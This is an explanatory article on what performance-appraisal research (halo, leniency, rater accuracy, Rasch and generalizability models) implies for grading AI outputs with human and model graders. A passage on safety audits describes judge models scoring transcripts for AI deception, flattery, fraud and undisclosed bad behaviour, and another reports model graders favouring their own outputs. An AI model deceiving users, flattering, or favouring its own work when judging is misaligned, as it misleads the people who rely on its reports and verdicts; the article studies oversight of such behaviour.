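# What performance appraisal research says about rating AI outputs

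## What halo and leniency are, and how AI outputs come to be rated

Performance appraisal is the regular judging of how well employees do their jobs. Usually a supervisor fills in a form once or twice a year and scores each worker on several qualities, such as reliability, initiative and tact. Employers rely on these scores to decide pay, promotion and dismissal, and psychologists have studied what goes wrong with them for about a century. Companies that build artificial intelligence now score their systems in much the same way. A person, or increasingly another AI system, reads an answer and scores it on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and safety.

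Appraisal relies on judgement because hardly any job produces a number that covers all of the work. A factory can count the parts a machinist makes, but the count leaves out how much steel he spoils and how well he teaches apprentices. An early manual, *Employment psychology*, gave managers a form with ten lines: attendance, industry, intelligence, speed, initiative, tact, executive ability, orderliness, personal habits and reliability. The manager graded each worker from first to fourth class on every line and entered a total at the bottom. A time clock could have supplied the attendance figure, but there was no similar way to measure tact.

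A grader is the person who gives the scores (appraisal researchers say "rater"). A criterion is a quality that gets its own score (they say "dimension"). A rubric is the written list of criteria, with any description of what each score means.

### Halo

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published an analysis of ratings on a US Army scale. *Procedures in employment psychology*, a 1920s personnel handbook, reports his figures for one judge who had scored 137 aviation cadets. Cadets with high marks for intelligence also tended to have high marks for leadership (a correlation of .58), physique (.51) and character (.64). A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive linear relation.

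Thorndike thought such figures too high and too even. A correlation of .51 between intelligence and physique would mean that the bright cadets tended, to a marked degree, to be the well-built ones. The three figures also sit within .13 of one another, although physique ought to have much less to do with intelligence than leadership or character does. This pattern fits a judge who had one general opinion of each cadet and let it influence every rating. Carelessness cannot explain it, because random scoring errors pull correlations toward zero. Thorndike concluded that graders were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities", as quoted by citeoriginal, an online collection of quoted definitions.

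Eight judges also scored the cadets, and their marks for general ability as an officer correlated .67 on average with their marks for flying. The handbook presents this as the same error because flying is such a specialised skill. This correlation is weaker evidence than the figure for physique, since an air service might reasonably count good flying as part of being a good officer.

Thorndike called the pattern halo. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than twenty articles from three psychology journals. It found four different ways of calculating halo but near agreement that halo is a grader's failure to tell apart distinct qualities that could vary independently.

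But qualities often do go together. A good restaurant owner hires a good cook and also trains the waiters, so places with better food tend to have better service, and an honest diner's scores for the two will correlate. This correlation is called true halo. If a diner charmed by the waiter gives the soup a higher mark than it deserves, the correlation this adds is illusory halo. Observed halo is the correlation found in the scores, such as Thorndike's .51. It can contain both kinds, and you can't tell from the scores alone how much of each is present.

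*Employment psychology* describes a foreman who discovered the illusory part of the halo in his own ranking. He thought highly of a new man who had a superior education, some polish and a pleasant, willing disposition. He later found that he had considerably overestimated the man's ability and intelligence, and moved him down to ninth place, where the man's test results had put him at the start.

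A general impression might affect the score for a specific criterion in two ways, which Saal and colleagues take from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In the weaker version, the grader lacks information about the criterion or finds it ambiguous, and uses the impression to fill the gap. For example, a foreman who has never seen a new worker deal with a complaint assumes he would do it well because he is pleasant. In the stronger version, which only an experiment can demonstrate, the grader has enough information to judge the criterion independently, but the impression changes the score anyway.

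### Leniency, severity and range restriction

Halo concerns the pattern of a grader's scores across criteria, while leniency and severity concern their level. Saal and colleagues trace "lenient" to a 1929 paper by Kneeland, who applied it to graders whose average scores were well above the middle of the scale, and "severe" to Ford, who in 1931 described graders whose scores clustered at the low end. The middle of the scale is a poor basis for comparison because employers select and train people so that the average worker will be better than middling. It is safer to compare the grader with a reference, such as the consensus of experts on the same work. A lenient grader consistently scores above the reference, and a severe one consistently scores below it.

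Suppose a worker deserves 2 for speed, 4 for tact and 3 for reliability. A lenient grader might give 3, 5 and 4. Every score is too high, but together they still show that the worker is tactful and slow. A grader showing a strong halo effect might give 3, 3 and 3. The average is correct, but the scores no longer show how the worker's tact, reliability and speed differ.

Range restriction is the use of only a narrow part of the scale, wherever that part lies. A supervisor who gives everyone a 4 out of 5 may be lenient or may have an excellent team, but either way nobody can use the scores to choose whom to promote. Textbooks often treat range restriction as the same thing as central tendency, the habit of avoiding both extremes. Saal and colleagues advise keeping the term "central tendency" for scores that bunch around the midpoint. AI systems can also restrict range. *Autorubric* (2026),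 which presents open-source software for grading with rubrics, warns that a language model asked directly for a score may settle on a single value, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. The model may also return tied whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals.

### How AI outputs get their scores

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. A computer can check some of that text, for example by comparing a sum with the known answer or running a piece of code. Other text, such as advice to a worried patient, has no answer key. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) explains that for tasks of this kind, rubrics supply the criteria for judging a response.

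Human graders do part of this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the Claude models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes workers, hired through outside platforms, who choose the responses they prefer, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures. Researchers have also published collections of human scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses seven of them, with scores for material including assistant replies, chatbot dialogues and student essays.

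A model grader is a language model instructed to score outputs. Its prompt contains the task, the output and one or more criteria with the permitted scores, and it returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch ran model graders both with one criterion per request and with the whole rubric in one request, which returned a verdict on each criterion. They also tested "decision models", which return only probabilities over the permitted answers and cost a small fraction as much.

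HealthBench is a rubric-based test that OpenAI built with 262 physicians across 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 criteria, with a separate list for each conversation. In an example from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles asks what she should know about starting insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A model grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, using a separate request for each one. The score is the points earned divided by the 22 positive points available, so an answer that does everything right scores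 1, and the same answer with one invented clinical detail scores 14/22, or .64.

*MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, tested one model grader on 29,511 HealthBench judgements that physicians had also made. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the grader scored .698 against the physicians' labels, and the physicians scored .672 against one another. The grader's result is respectable, but the physicians' limited agreement makes their labels an imprecise standard. Both figures also treat each judgement separately, so they do not isolate halo, which would appear as errors in the same direction across several criteria for the same answer.

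Verdicts on the same task can cluster strongly, as a legal test in Anthropic's card suggests. Each task has between 23 and 194 criteria (median 56), and a model passes only by meeting all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of criteria on average and passed 19.09% of tasks. If each verdict had independently had a 90.81% chance of success, the model would have passed only about 11% of even the tasks with the fewest criteria, and less than 1% of tasks with 56. Much of this clustering must be true halo or differences in difficulty, since some tasks are easier and careful work tends to be careful throughout. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may have added to it.

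Some designers try to remove overlap between rubric criteria. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires each criterion to test exactly one aspect and to have a score that does not depend on the others. Five model graders then score every response. The rule removes double counting, but good qualities can still occur together in the responses, and a grader's judgment on one criterion can still influence its judgment on the next.

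Rubric scores also serve as training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, each answer gets a number, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tried two ways to produce this number. In the first, a model grader judges each criterion independently, and the reward is the weighted sum of the criteria met, normalised so that rubrics of different lengths are comparable. In the second, the grader receives all the criteria at once and returns one overall score, which leaves the weighing to the model. A drawback of adding up points, as Yazdani and colleagues observe, is that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. In the insulin example, an answer that explains the treatment and calms the fear of needles earns 11 points, and so does one that covers only monitoring and dosing.

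*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes training a model to write research reports, found that scoring one report against its full rubric would take dozens of requests. The developers had a strong model produce scores and explanations, trained a dedicated grader on these, and used that grader as the main source of reward. The grader's training therefore treated any halo or leniency in the strong model's scores as correct.

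Safety audits come closest to the old ten-line form. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions per model, in which an investigator model steered the model under test through simulated situations, many of which invited it to misbehave. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen criteria, including deception of users, flattery, fraud and help with weapons. With few exceptions, it scored every transcript on every criterion, so a conversation about personal finance also got a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and are useful mainly for comparing models. Some criteria also overlap by definition. "Failure to disclose bad or lazy behavior" covers important omissions about the model's own actions, and "important omissions" is also a separate criterion, so a high correlation between the two would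 not be a sign that the judge scored badly.

Outsiders can run similar audits with Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The nonprofit Meridian Labs took over its development in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in criteria, each scored from 1 to 10 with a written justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic describes using the scores to pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to read.

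### Supervisors and model graders compared

In both performance appraisal and the rating of AI outputs, one grader scores the same thing on several criteria, and no outside measure covers everything being judged. A language model's scores can show the patterns that Thorndike and his successors described, whether or not the model forms anything like an impression. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies statistical methods for human raters to twelve model graders and reports that severity was the dominant effect. The models graded student essays, so the result bears on AI outputs only indirectly.

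A supervisor scores months of behaviour from memory, having seen only part of it. A grader of AI outputs usually has the whole text in view. This leaves less room for the weaker kind of halo, in which an impression fills in for missing information, but the stronger kind can occur even when nothing is missing. Graders of AI outputs can also lack information. A grader who cannot check a medical claim may judge its accuracy by how fluent the prose is, and an audit judge must score a transcript on criteria for which it contains almost no evidence.

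People also remember their earlier scores. A supervisor who rates the same worker twice in one week will probably repeat the first ratings. A model grader can score the same item a hundred times in separate requests, none of which contains the earlier scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* uses this to have every model score every essay repeatedly, for more than 100,000 scores in all, which no human panel could do. Repetition shows how much of a score is due to chance, but it doesn't reveal or remove a constant error. A grader that is one point too lenient will still be one point too lenient on average, however many times it scores the item.

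Some supervisors in a large firm rate more leniently than others, so a worker's score depends partly on who rates him. A benchmark often uses a single model as the grader. The grader's severity then affects every model under test, and comparisons among them can still be valid as long as the grader stays the same. *MeditronFO* used a different grader from the original HealthBench and for that reason does not compare its scores with the published ones.

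Finally, a supervisor knows the person being rated and must keep working with them. *Procedures in employment psychology* cites one study in which judges rated their friends higher than others, and another in which supervisors favoured long-serving employees, partly because a supervisor will not admit that years under his direction brought no improvement. A model grader has no friendships or working relationships to protect, but it may still have some connection to what it scores. Rao and Callison-Burch note earlier evidence of "self-enhancement" bias, in which models favour their own outputs, and the judge in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 was its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5.

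## Measuring rating error, and why the measures said little about accuracy

Researchers infer halo and leniency from patterns across a set of scores, because a single score can't reveal either. For decades, they judged rating forms and training courses by how much they reduced these patterns. This was convenient because researchers could calculate the patterns from the scores alone, without knowing how good the work was. But they were assuming that graders whose scores show little halo or leniency are accurate. When psychologists tested this assumption, they found almost no connection between these patterns and accuracy.

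### The standard measures

Suppose one grader scores $n$ answers on $k$ criteria, and let $y_{ic}$ be the score of answer $i$ on criterion $c$. Then $\bar{y}_i$ is answer $i$'s average across the criteria, $\bar{y}_c$ is criterion $c$'s average across the answers, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the scores. The simplest measures in Saal and colleagues' catalogue can be calculated from these scores and averages alone.

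Leniency is the grader's average minus the midpoint $m$ of the scale:

$$\text{leniency} = \bar{y} - m$$

Halo has two simple measures. One is the correlation, across answers, between the scores on two criteria, and a high correlation counts as halo. The other is the spread of a single answer's scores across the criteria, and here a small value counts as halo:

$$s_i^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c (y_{ic}-\bar{y}_i)^2$$

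Range restriction is a small spread in the other direction, across answers on one criterion:

$$s_c^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_{ic}-\bar{y}_c)^2$$

Researchers who have several graders scoring the same people can also use analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. If the graders' averages differ by more than chance would explain, some of them are more lenient than others. If one grader rates a particular worker higher than the other graders do, and does so on every criterion at once, the analysis registers an interaction between grader and worker, which many researchers read as halo. They judge its size by the ratio

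$$\frac{MS(\text{graders}\times\text{workers})}{MS(\text{graders}\times\text{workers}\times\text{criteria})}$$

where $MS$, the mean square, is the amount of variation from a source, adjusted for the number of independent comparisons behind it.

These alternatives can lead to opposite conclusions. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two forms, an ordinary graphic scale and a "mixed standard" scale, which shuffles descriptions of good, middling and poor work. The graphic form had less halo when halo was measured by the correlations among criteria, but the mixed form had less when it was measured by the spread across criteria or by the interaction of grader and worker. The average rating could also be used to favour either form. An average near the midpoint counts as freedom from leniency, which made the mixed form look better, but it also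 counts as a sign of central tendency, which made the graphic form look better.

None of these measures separates the grader's errors from real differences in the work. The problem is worst when many people rate only one person, as when a class rates its teacher. A benchmark with a single model grader instead has many answers but no second grader, so analysis of variance cannot estimate how much that grader's severity differs from other graders'.

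### Four components of accuracy

To measure accuracy, researchers compare each score with a true score, usually an average or consensus of experts. The American educational psychologist Lee Cronbach showed that a single total of the errors hides too much. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, was writing about people who predict how someone else will fill in a questionnaire, but his algebra applies to any table of scores. (Later researchers usually cite the journal version of 1955.)

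Write $x_{ic}$ for the true score and $e_{ic} = y_{ic} - x_{ic}$ for the grader's error. The average squared error is the sum of four parts:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,c} e_{ic}^2 = E^2 + DE^2 + SA^2 + DA^2$$

| Component | Formula | A large value means the grader is wrong about |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | $E^2 = \bar{e}^2$ | the overall level of the scores |
| Differential elevation | $DE^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\bar{e}_i-\bar{e})^2$ | which answers are better overall |
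| Stereotype accuracy | $SA^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_c(\bar{e}_c-\bar{e})^2$ | which criteria the whole group does well or badly on |
| Differential accuracy | $DA^2 = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,c}(e_{ic}-\bar{e}_i-\bar{e}_c+\bar{e})^2$ | which answer is strong on which criterion |

The names are confusing because all four measure error, including the two called "accuracy". Cronbach's formulas sum across the criteria, while these average across them, which changes only the size of the numbers.

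Which component matters depends on the decision. Dickinson (1986), in *Performance Ratings*, a technical paper for the US Air Force, connects differential elevation with promotion, where a supervisor has to know who is best overall. Stereotype accuracy matters when choosing a training course for a whole department, and differential accuracy when giving feedback to one employee. Similarly, an AI leaderboard has to rank the better models higher. A developer deciding what to work on next needs to know whether the model is generally weaker on clarity or on accuracy, and anyone fixing a particular answer needs to know what is wrong with it.

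An example shows how the components differ from the error measures. Three graders score two answers, A and B, for accuracy and clarity on a scale of 1 to 5. A is accurate but unclear, and B is clear but inaccurate. The table lists the spreads as standard deviations (the square roots of $s_i^2$ and $s_c^2$), and its last two columns list the square roots of $E$ and $DA$, so every figure is in scale points.

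| | A: accuracy, clarity | B: accuracy, clarity | Average | Spread across criteria | Spread across answers | Elevation error | Differential error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Grader 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Grader 2 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grader 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Grader 1's errors are all +1. Subtracting the average error leaves nothing, so the differential error is 0. Grader 2's errors are −1 and +1 on answer A and +1 and −1 on answer B. They average zero for each answer and each criterion, so all of the error is differential, and $DA^2 = (1+1+1+1)/4 = 1$. Grader 3's errors have the same pattern but are twice as large, so $DA^2 = 4$ and the differential error is 2. The other two components are zero for every grader, because the two answers are equally good overall and the two criteria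 have the same average.

On the error measures, Grader 1 shows leniency and Grader 2 shows halo and range restriction. Grader 3 shows no error because its average and spreads match the true scores exactly, yet it is wrong about every difference in the table. A script with an ordinary bug, such as reading the two scores in the wrong order, would produce the same result.

The total error is not a much better guide. It is 1 for both Grader 1 and Grader 2, although only Grader 1's scores would help somebody revise the answers. Grader 1's leniency can still lead to wrong decisions. If an answer must score at least 3 on every criterion to pass, both answers should fail, but Grader 1 passes both. Grader 3 correctly fails both answers, but for the wrong reason in each case.

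### When a narrow spread is the better choice

Cronbach's algebra also explains why a spread-out set of scores is no sign of quality. For a single criterion, the differential component works out as

$$DA_c^2 = \sigma_y^2 + \sigma_x^2 - 2r\,\sigma_y\sigma_x$$

Here $\sigma_x$ is the true spread among the people rated, $\sigma_y$ is the spread in the grader's scores, and $r$ is the correlation between the true scores and the grader's scores, all after removing differences in overall level. The error is smallest when $\sigma_y = r\sigma_x$, so a grader who cannot tell people apart well minimizes error by giving them fairly similar scores.

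One of Cronbach's illustrations is a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of about 16. Suppose her estimates correlate .40 with the real figures and she gets the class average right. If she spreads her estimates as widely as the real scores, her typical error is about 17.5 points. If she gives every pupil the class average, her typical error is 16. It is smallest, about 14.7, when her estimates have a standard deviation of 6.4. Range restriction, which textbooks list as a fault, reduces her error here because her estimates are only weakly related to the real scores. The same arithmetic applies to a model grader whose prompt tells it to use the whole scale. The instruction may well widen the scores, but it lowers the error only if the grader can tell the answers apart well enough to justify the extra spread.

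Halo, too, can either lower or raise accuracy. Someone who judges one trait perfectly but wrongly assumes that a second always goes with it will make mistakes about the second. The same assumption helps in cases where the two do go together. Cronbach cites a study in which judges predicted two results from each patient's vocabulary test and tended to expect the two to go together. They did well when that was true, but could not be right about both results when they ran in opposite directions.

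### Borman's taped performances

To test the error measures properly, researchers needed work whose real quality they knew. Walter Borman, an industrial psychologist in Minneapolis, scripted such work in the 1970s. His *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (1979) gives the fullest account.

Borman chose two jobs, a recruiter interviewing an applicant and a manager talking with a problem employee, and developed six criteria for the recruiter and seven for the manager, each on a seven-point scale. Five experts estimated how strongly the criteria correlate in real life. He then generated a profile of intended scores for each performer, with roughly those correlations between criteria, so that the performances would contain a realistic amount of true halo. Actors performed sixteen scripts, eight for each job, on videotapes of five to nine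 minutes. Each script was meant to show the performer at the intended level on every criterion.

Borman used the average ratings of fourteen experts, half of them psychology graduate students and half practising industrial psychologists, as the true scores. The experts studied the scripts and rating scales beforehand and had time to review their notes. Some had written scripts or acted in the tapes, but none rated their own performance or knew the statistics of the intended scores. Their average ratings correlated with the intended scores at a median of .91 across criteria. Then 146 students watched the tapes in random order and rated each performer before going on to the next.

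For each criterion, Borman measured a student's accuracy as the correlation, across performers, between the student's ratings and the true scores. He called this differential accuracy after Cronbach's component, but it is narrower because a correlation ignores the level and spread of the scores. In the example above, Grader 1 would get a perfect 1 and Grader 3 would get −1. Grader 2's correlation can't be calculated because that grader's scores never vary.

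Borman (1977), in *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, examined whether the 146 students rated recruiters and managers in the same way. Students who showed halo or range restriction with one job tended to show it with the other, so these errors were reasonably stable. Leniency did not carry over. Accuracy carried over moderately, with a consistency of .46 on a scale where 1 would be perfect. At least two of the error measures therefore picked up something real about the students, but this did not show whether those measures were related to accuracy.

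### What the comparisons found

Murphy and Balzer's meta-analysis, *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989), statistically combined ten earlier studies, with a total sample of 1,096, to estimate how measures of halo, leniency and range restriction correlate with Cronbach's four measures of accuracy. The average correlation was .05, which means that a grader's result on an error measure accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the differences in accuracy.

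An average correlation near zero could hide situations in which the error measures work well, so Murphy and Balzer looked for conditions that changed the relationship and found none. They also estimated the correlation in the most favourable cases, correcting for noise in the measures and for samples with little variation. Its 90th percentile averaged .11, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in accuracy. They recommended against using error measures as an indirect sign of accuracy.

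For comparison, tests of personality, interests, ability and background accounted for about 17 per cent of the differences in accuracy among Borman's students. The more accurate students tended to be intelligent and detail-oriented and to have good grades. The comparison slightly favours the tests because he combined sixteen predictors, but the gap is very wide.

The evidence has two weaknesses. According to Dickinson, most accuracy studies used tapes of only four to eight performers, and statistics from so few performers are noisy. Noise pulls correlations toward zero, and the corrected figure of .11 accounts for this only imperfectly. The studies were also artificial, because students rated strangers after a few minutes of tape and had no stake in the result. This matters less for AI grading, since a grader who reads one answer and scores it immediately is much closer to Borman's students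 than to a supervisor. Training studies are consistent with the meta-analysis. Dickinson reports that Borman's warnings to graders about halo and leniency reduced both without making the ratings more accurate.

Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, argued that there was no agreement on what halo means, although Saal and colleagues had reported near agreement. They also found that researchers' definitions of halo were not systematically related to the measures they chose, that the measures did not correlate strongly with one another, and that neither the definitions nor the measures were related to accuracy. They doubted that halo measures could test the quality of ratings, but still thought them useful for studying how graders think, where a habit of scoring everything alike is interesting whether or not it leads to mistakes.

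### Whose scores are true?

All of this evidence depends on the true scores, and Borman himself raised the problem of what makes an expert's score true. He gave the example of dominance, which a psychologist could measure from peer ratings, a self-description or a personality test, with no final authority on which to believe. He proposed defining each criterion carefully, collecting several independent measures of it and trusting them when they agree.

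In Borman's data, the experts' average scores mostly agreed with the scores the script was meant to convey, but on one criterion the two correlated only .42. Either the script and the actors failed to show what Borman intended, or the experts misjudged it. Borman reasonably used the experts' scores throughout, but on that criterion a student whose ratings matched the intended scores could have been scored as inaccurate.

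Experts also disagree with each other. *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings* (Borman, 1978) describes graders who knew the two jobs very well, had ample opportunity to observe the performers and used a relatively advanced rating form. Their agreement was still "far from perfect". The 1977 paper seems to contradict this, because it reports agreement of .97 among the 14 experts. The most likely explanation is that .97 describes the average of all 14, which can be very stable even when individual experts disagree.

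Experts can also agree and still be wrong. If they all let a performer's charm raise their scores for organisation, their average will include that halo, and a student rater who makes the same error will look more accurate than one who avoids it. Saal and colleagues quote the psychologist Robert Wherry's warning that apparent reliability "may be due to bias rather than true score".

This objection weakens the near-zero result. If true scores are unreliable, the real correlation between error and accuracy might be somewhat larger than .05, but nobody has shown that it is large. The worked example also doesn't depend on experts, because Grader 3's ratings are wrong by construction, and the error measures still don't detect the problem.

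AI researchers face the same difficulty when they use human judgements as the standard. The HealthBench physicians, for example, agreed with one another only moderately. Researchers can sometimes avoid this difficulty by constructing the answers that raters judge, much as Borman constructed the performances.

### Model graders: consistent and still wrong

For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) made 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims. Zhu put a random subset of the claims into each answer and often replaced a missing claim with a sentence about something closely related. Zhu therefore knew the correct verdict on every claim. A model grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marked each claim as present or absent and returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

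Zhu was interested in internal consistency, a statistic from educational testing that some AI researchers have begun to apply to model graders. In its standardised form it depends only on the number of criteria $k$ and the average correlation among them, $\bar{r}$:

$$\frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

Test designers like high correlations among questions, because questions that measure the same ability should go together. Appraisal researchers treated high correlations among criteria as a rating error, which they called halo. So the same rise in correlations can make scores look more reliable to test designers and more defective to appraisal researchers.

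Zhu's figures show that the statistic, under either name, is a poor guide to accuracy. Internal consistency was .5223 for the model's verdicts and .5231 for the correct ones, and the average correlation among criteria was the same to three decimal places. By the usual correlation measure, the model had added no halo. Yet it got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a claim that was missing. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of the claims that were there.

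The close match was partly luck, as Zhu points out. Errors scattered at random would have lowered internal consistency to about .47, but this grader's errors clustered by question and within answers, which raised it. Errors that cluster within an answer are what halo would look like, so the grader may have added some halo that its scattered errors hid. In Zhu's simulations, with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality could move the average coefficient from .01 to .68. The experiment used one model and artificial answers, so the error rates may not generalise, but the arithmetic does not depend on either.

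Repeatability is another tempting substitute for accuracy, and it is easy to check in model graders. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared consistency with correctness in an audit of 21 model graders from nine providers, covering about 541,000 judgements. The graders chose the better of two responses rather than scoring separate criteria, so the audit provides no evidence about halo.

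The main measure of agreement with the reference verdicts was Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. If a grader and a reference each favour the first response half the time, they would agree on half the pairs by chance, so an agreement rate of 80% gives a kappa of .60.

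On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses that human experts had compared in pairs, the graders matched the humans on 79% to 85% of pairs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only .38 to .51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because with three equally common verdicts (first, second or tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about .78. The percentages leave out pairs that the humans called a tie, and if the kappa figures include those pairs, ties account for part of the gap.

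The audit measured repeatability by giving the same pairs to 16 of the graders several times. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability, .992 where 1 is perfect. It also favoured responses in one position on the page. When the auditors showed each pair in both orders, it chose the response in that position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers, its kappa was .289, the third lowest of the 21 graders.

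A highly repeatable grader can also be accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored .977 on the same test, with little position bias and a JudgeBench kappa of .841. A grader that keeps changing its verdict on the same pair must be wrong some of the time, so very low repeatability rules out high accuracy. But the auditors ran every model at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so much of a high repeatability score may reflect that setting. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the rate of identical verdicts fell from above 95% at temperature 0 to as low as 70% at temperature 1. The newest models in the audit date from March 2026, and the auditors switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so stronger graders may score higher on kappa.

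Comparing graders' verdicts with trusted ones is the better test, though the result depends on what the trusted verdicts are based on. Of 21 graders, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which uses human preference as the standard, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which uses objective correctness.

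## Graders who are too harsh or too lenient: estimating and correcting it

Severity should be the easiest grading error to correct when it is about the same size for all the work. If a grader scores everything one point too low, adding a point corrects every score. Often, though, the size of the error varies from one piece of work to another. Before correcting any scores, someone also has to show that they are low because the grader is harsh and not because the work is poor.

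### Telling a harsh grader from weak work

Suppose Grader 1 scores answers A to C and averages 4, while Grader 2 scores answers D to F and averages 3. Grader 2 may be harsher, or answers D to F may be worse, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. If both graders score the same answers, the difference between their averages estimates how much harsher one is than the other.

A statistician can compare two graders who scored none of the same answers if a third grader shares some answers with each of them. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, describes a German writing test with 307 candidates and 18 graders. Two graders scored each essay. One of the 18 worked only as a link, scoring two essays from each of the other 17 graders' workloads so that all of them could be compared.

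Two of these graders, Raters 13 and 03, scored the same 21 essays on a four-level scale. Their scores correlated at .66, so they ranked the essays in a similar order, but they gave the same level to only five. Rater 03 gave a higher level to each of the other 16. The average gap was about one level, which can easily make the difference in whether a candidate gets a university place.

Subtracting one level from all of Rater 03's scores would raise the number of exact agreements from 5 to 10. Severity therefore explains a good part of this disagreement, but about half of the essays would still get different levels. The overlap also doesn't show whether Rater 13 is harsh, Rater 03 is lenient, or both.

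### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages becomes awkward when many graders overlap only partly and some criteria are harder than others. The many-facet Rasch model estimates all of these things together. Let $P_k$ be the probability that grader $g$ gives answer $i$ a score of $k$ on criterion $c$. In the form that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use for model graders, the equation is

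$$\log\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_i - \delta_c - \alpha_g - \tau_k$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits, of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores, such as 4 rather than 3. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\delta_c$ is the difficulty of the criterion and $\alpha_g$ is the severity of the grader. The threshold $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to score $k$, whoever is grading.

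Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion is clarity with a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5. For a grader with a severity of 0, the log-odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are $1 - 0 - 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The odds are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, so if the answer gets either a 3 or a 4, it gets the 4 about 62% of the time. For a harsher grader with a severity of 1, the log-odds are −0.5, and the same answer's chance of getting the 4 falls to 38%.

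Software searches for the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that best fit the whole table of scores. The estimated $\theta_i$ then measures the answer's quality, adjusted for which graders scored it.

The equation contains only differences, so adding 1 to every answer's quality and 1 to every grader's severity leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose a zero, such as the panel's average severity or a trusted human score. With the panel average as zero, the analyst can use the model to compare graders with one another but can't tell whether the whole panel is too lenient. Detecting an error that all the graders share requires an outside reference.

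The basic equation also gives each grader a single severity for all criteria and answers. Researchers can test this assumption by adding a term for a particular combination, such as one grader on one criterion. If that term clearly differs from zero, a single severity doesn't describe that grader well enough.

### How much of a score belongs to the grader

Generalizability theory takes the pieces into which analysis of variance divides a set of scores and uses them to predict how dependable a score will be. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, set out the standard formulas. For people $p$, tasks $t$ and graders $g$, each score is a sum of effects:

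$$X_{ptg} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_g + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pg} + \nu_{tg} + \nu_{ptg,e}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_p$ is how good the person is and $\nu_g$ is the grader's severity. A term with two letters is an interaction. For example, $\nu_{pg}$ is what one grader adds for one particular person, beyond the grader's usual severity. The last term combines the three-way interaction with random error. Each effect has a variance $\sigma^2$, and when $n_t$ tasks and $n_g$ graders are used to compare people, the dependability of the comparison is

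$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_{pt}^2/n_t + \sigma_{pg}^2/n_g + \sigma_{ptg,e}^2/(n_t n_g)}$$

The denominator omits the severity variance $\sigma_g^2$ because, when the same graders score everybody, a harsh grader lowers every score equally and doesn't change how people compare. If different people get different graders, $\sigma_g^2$ is also a source of error and should be added to the denominator.

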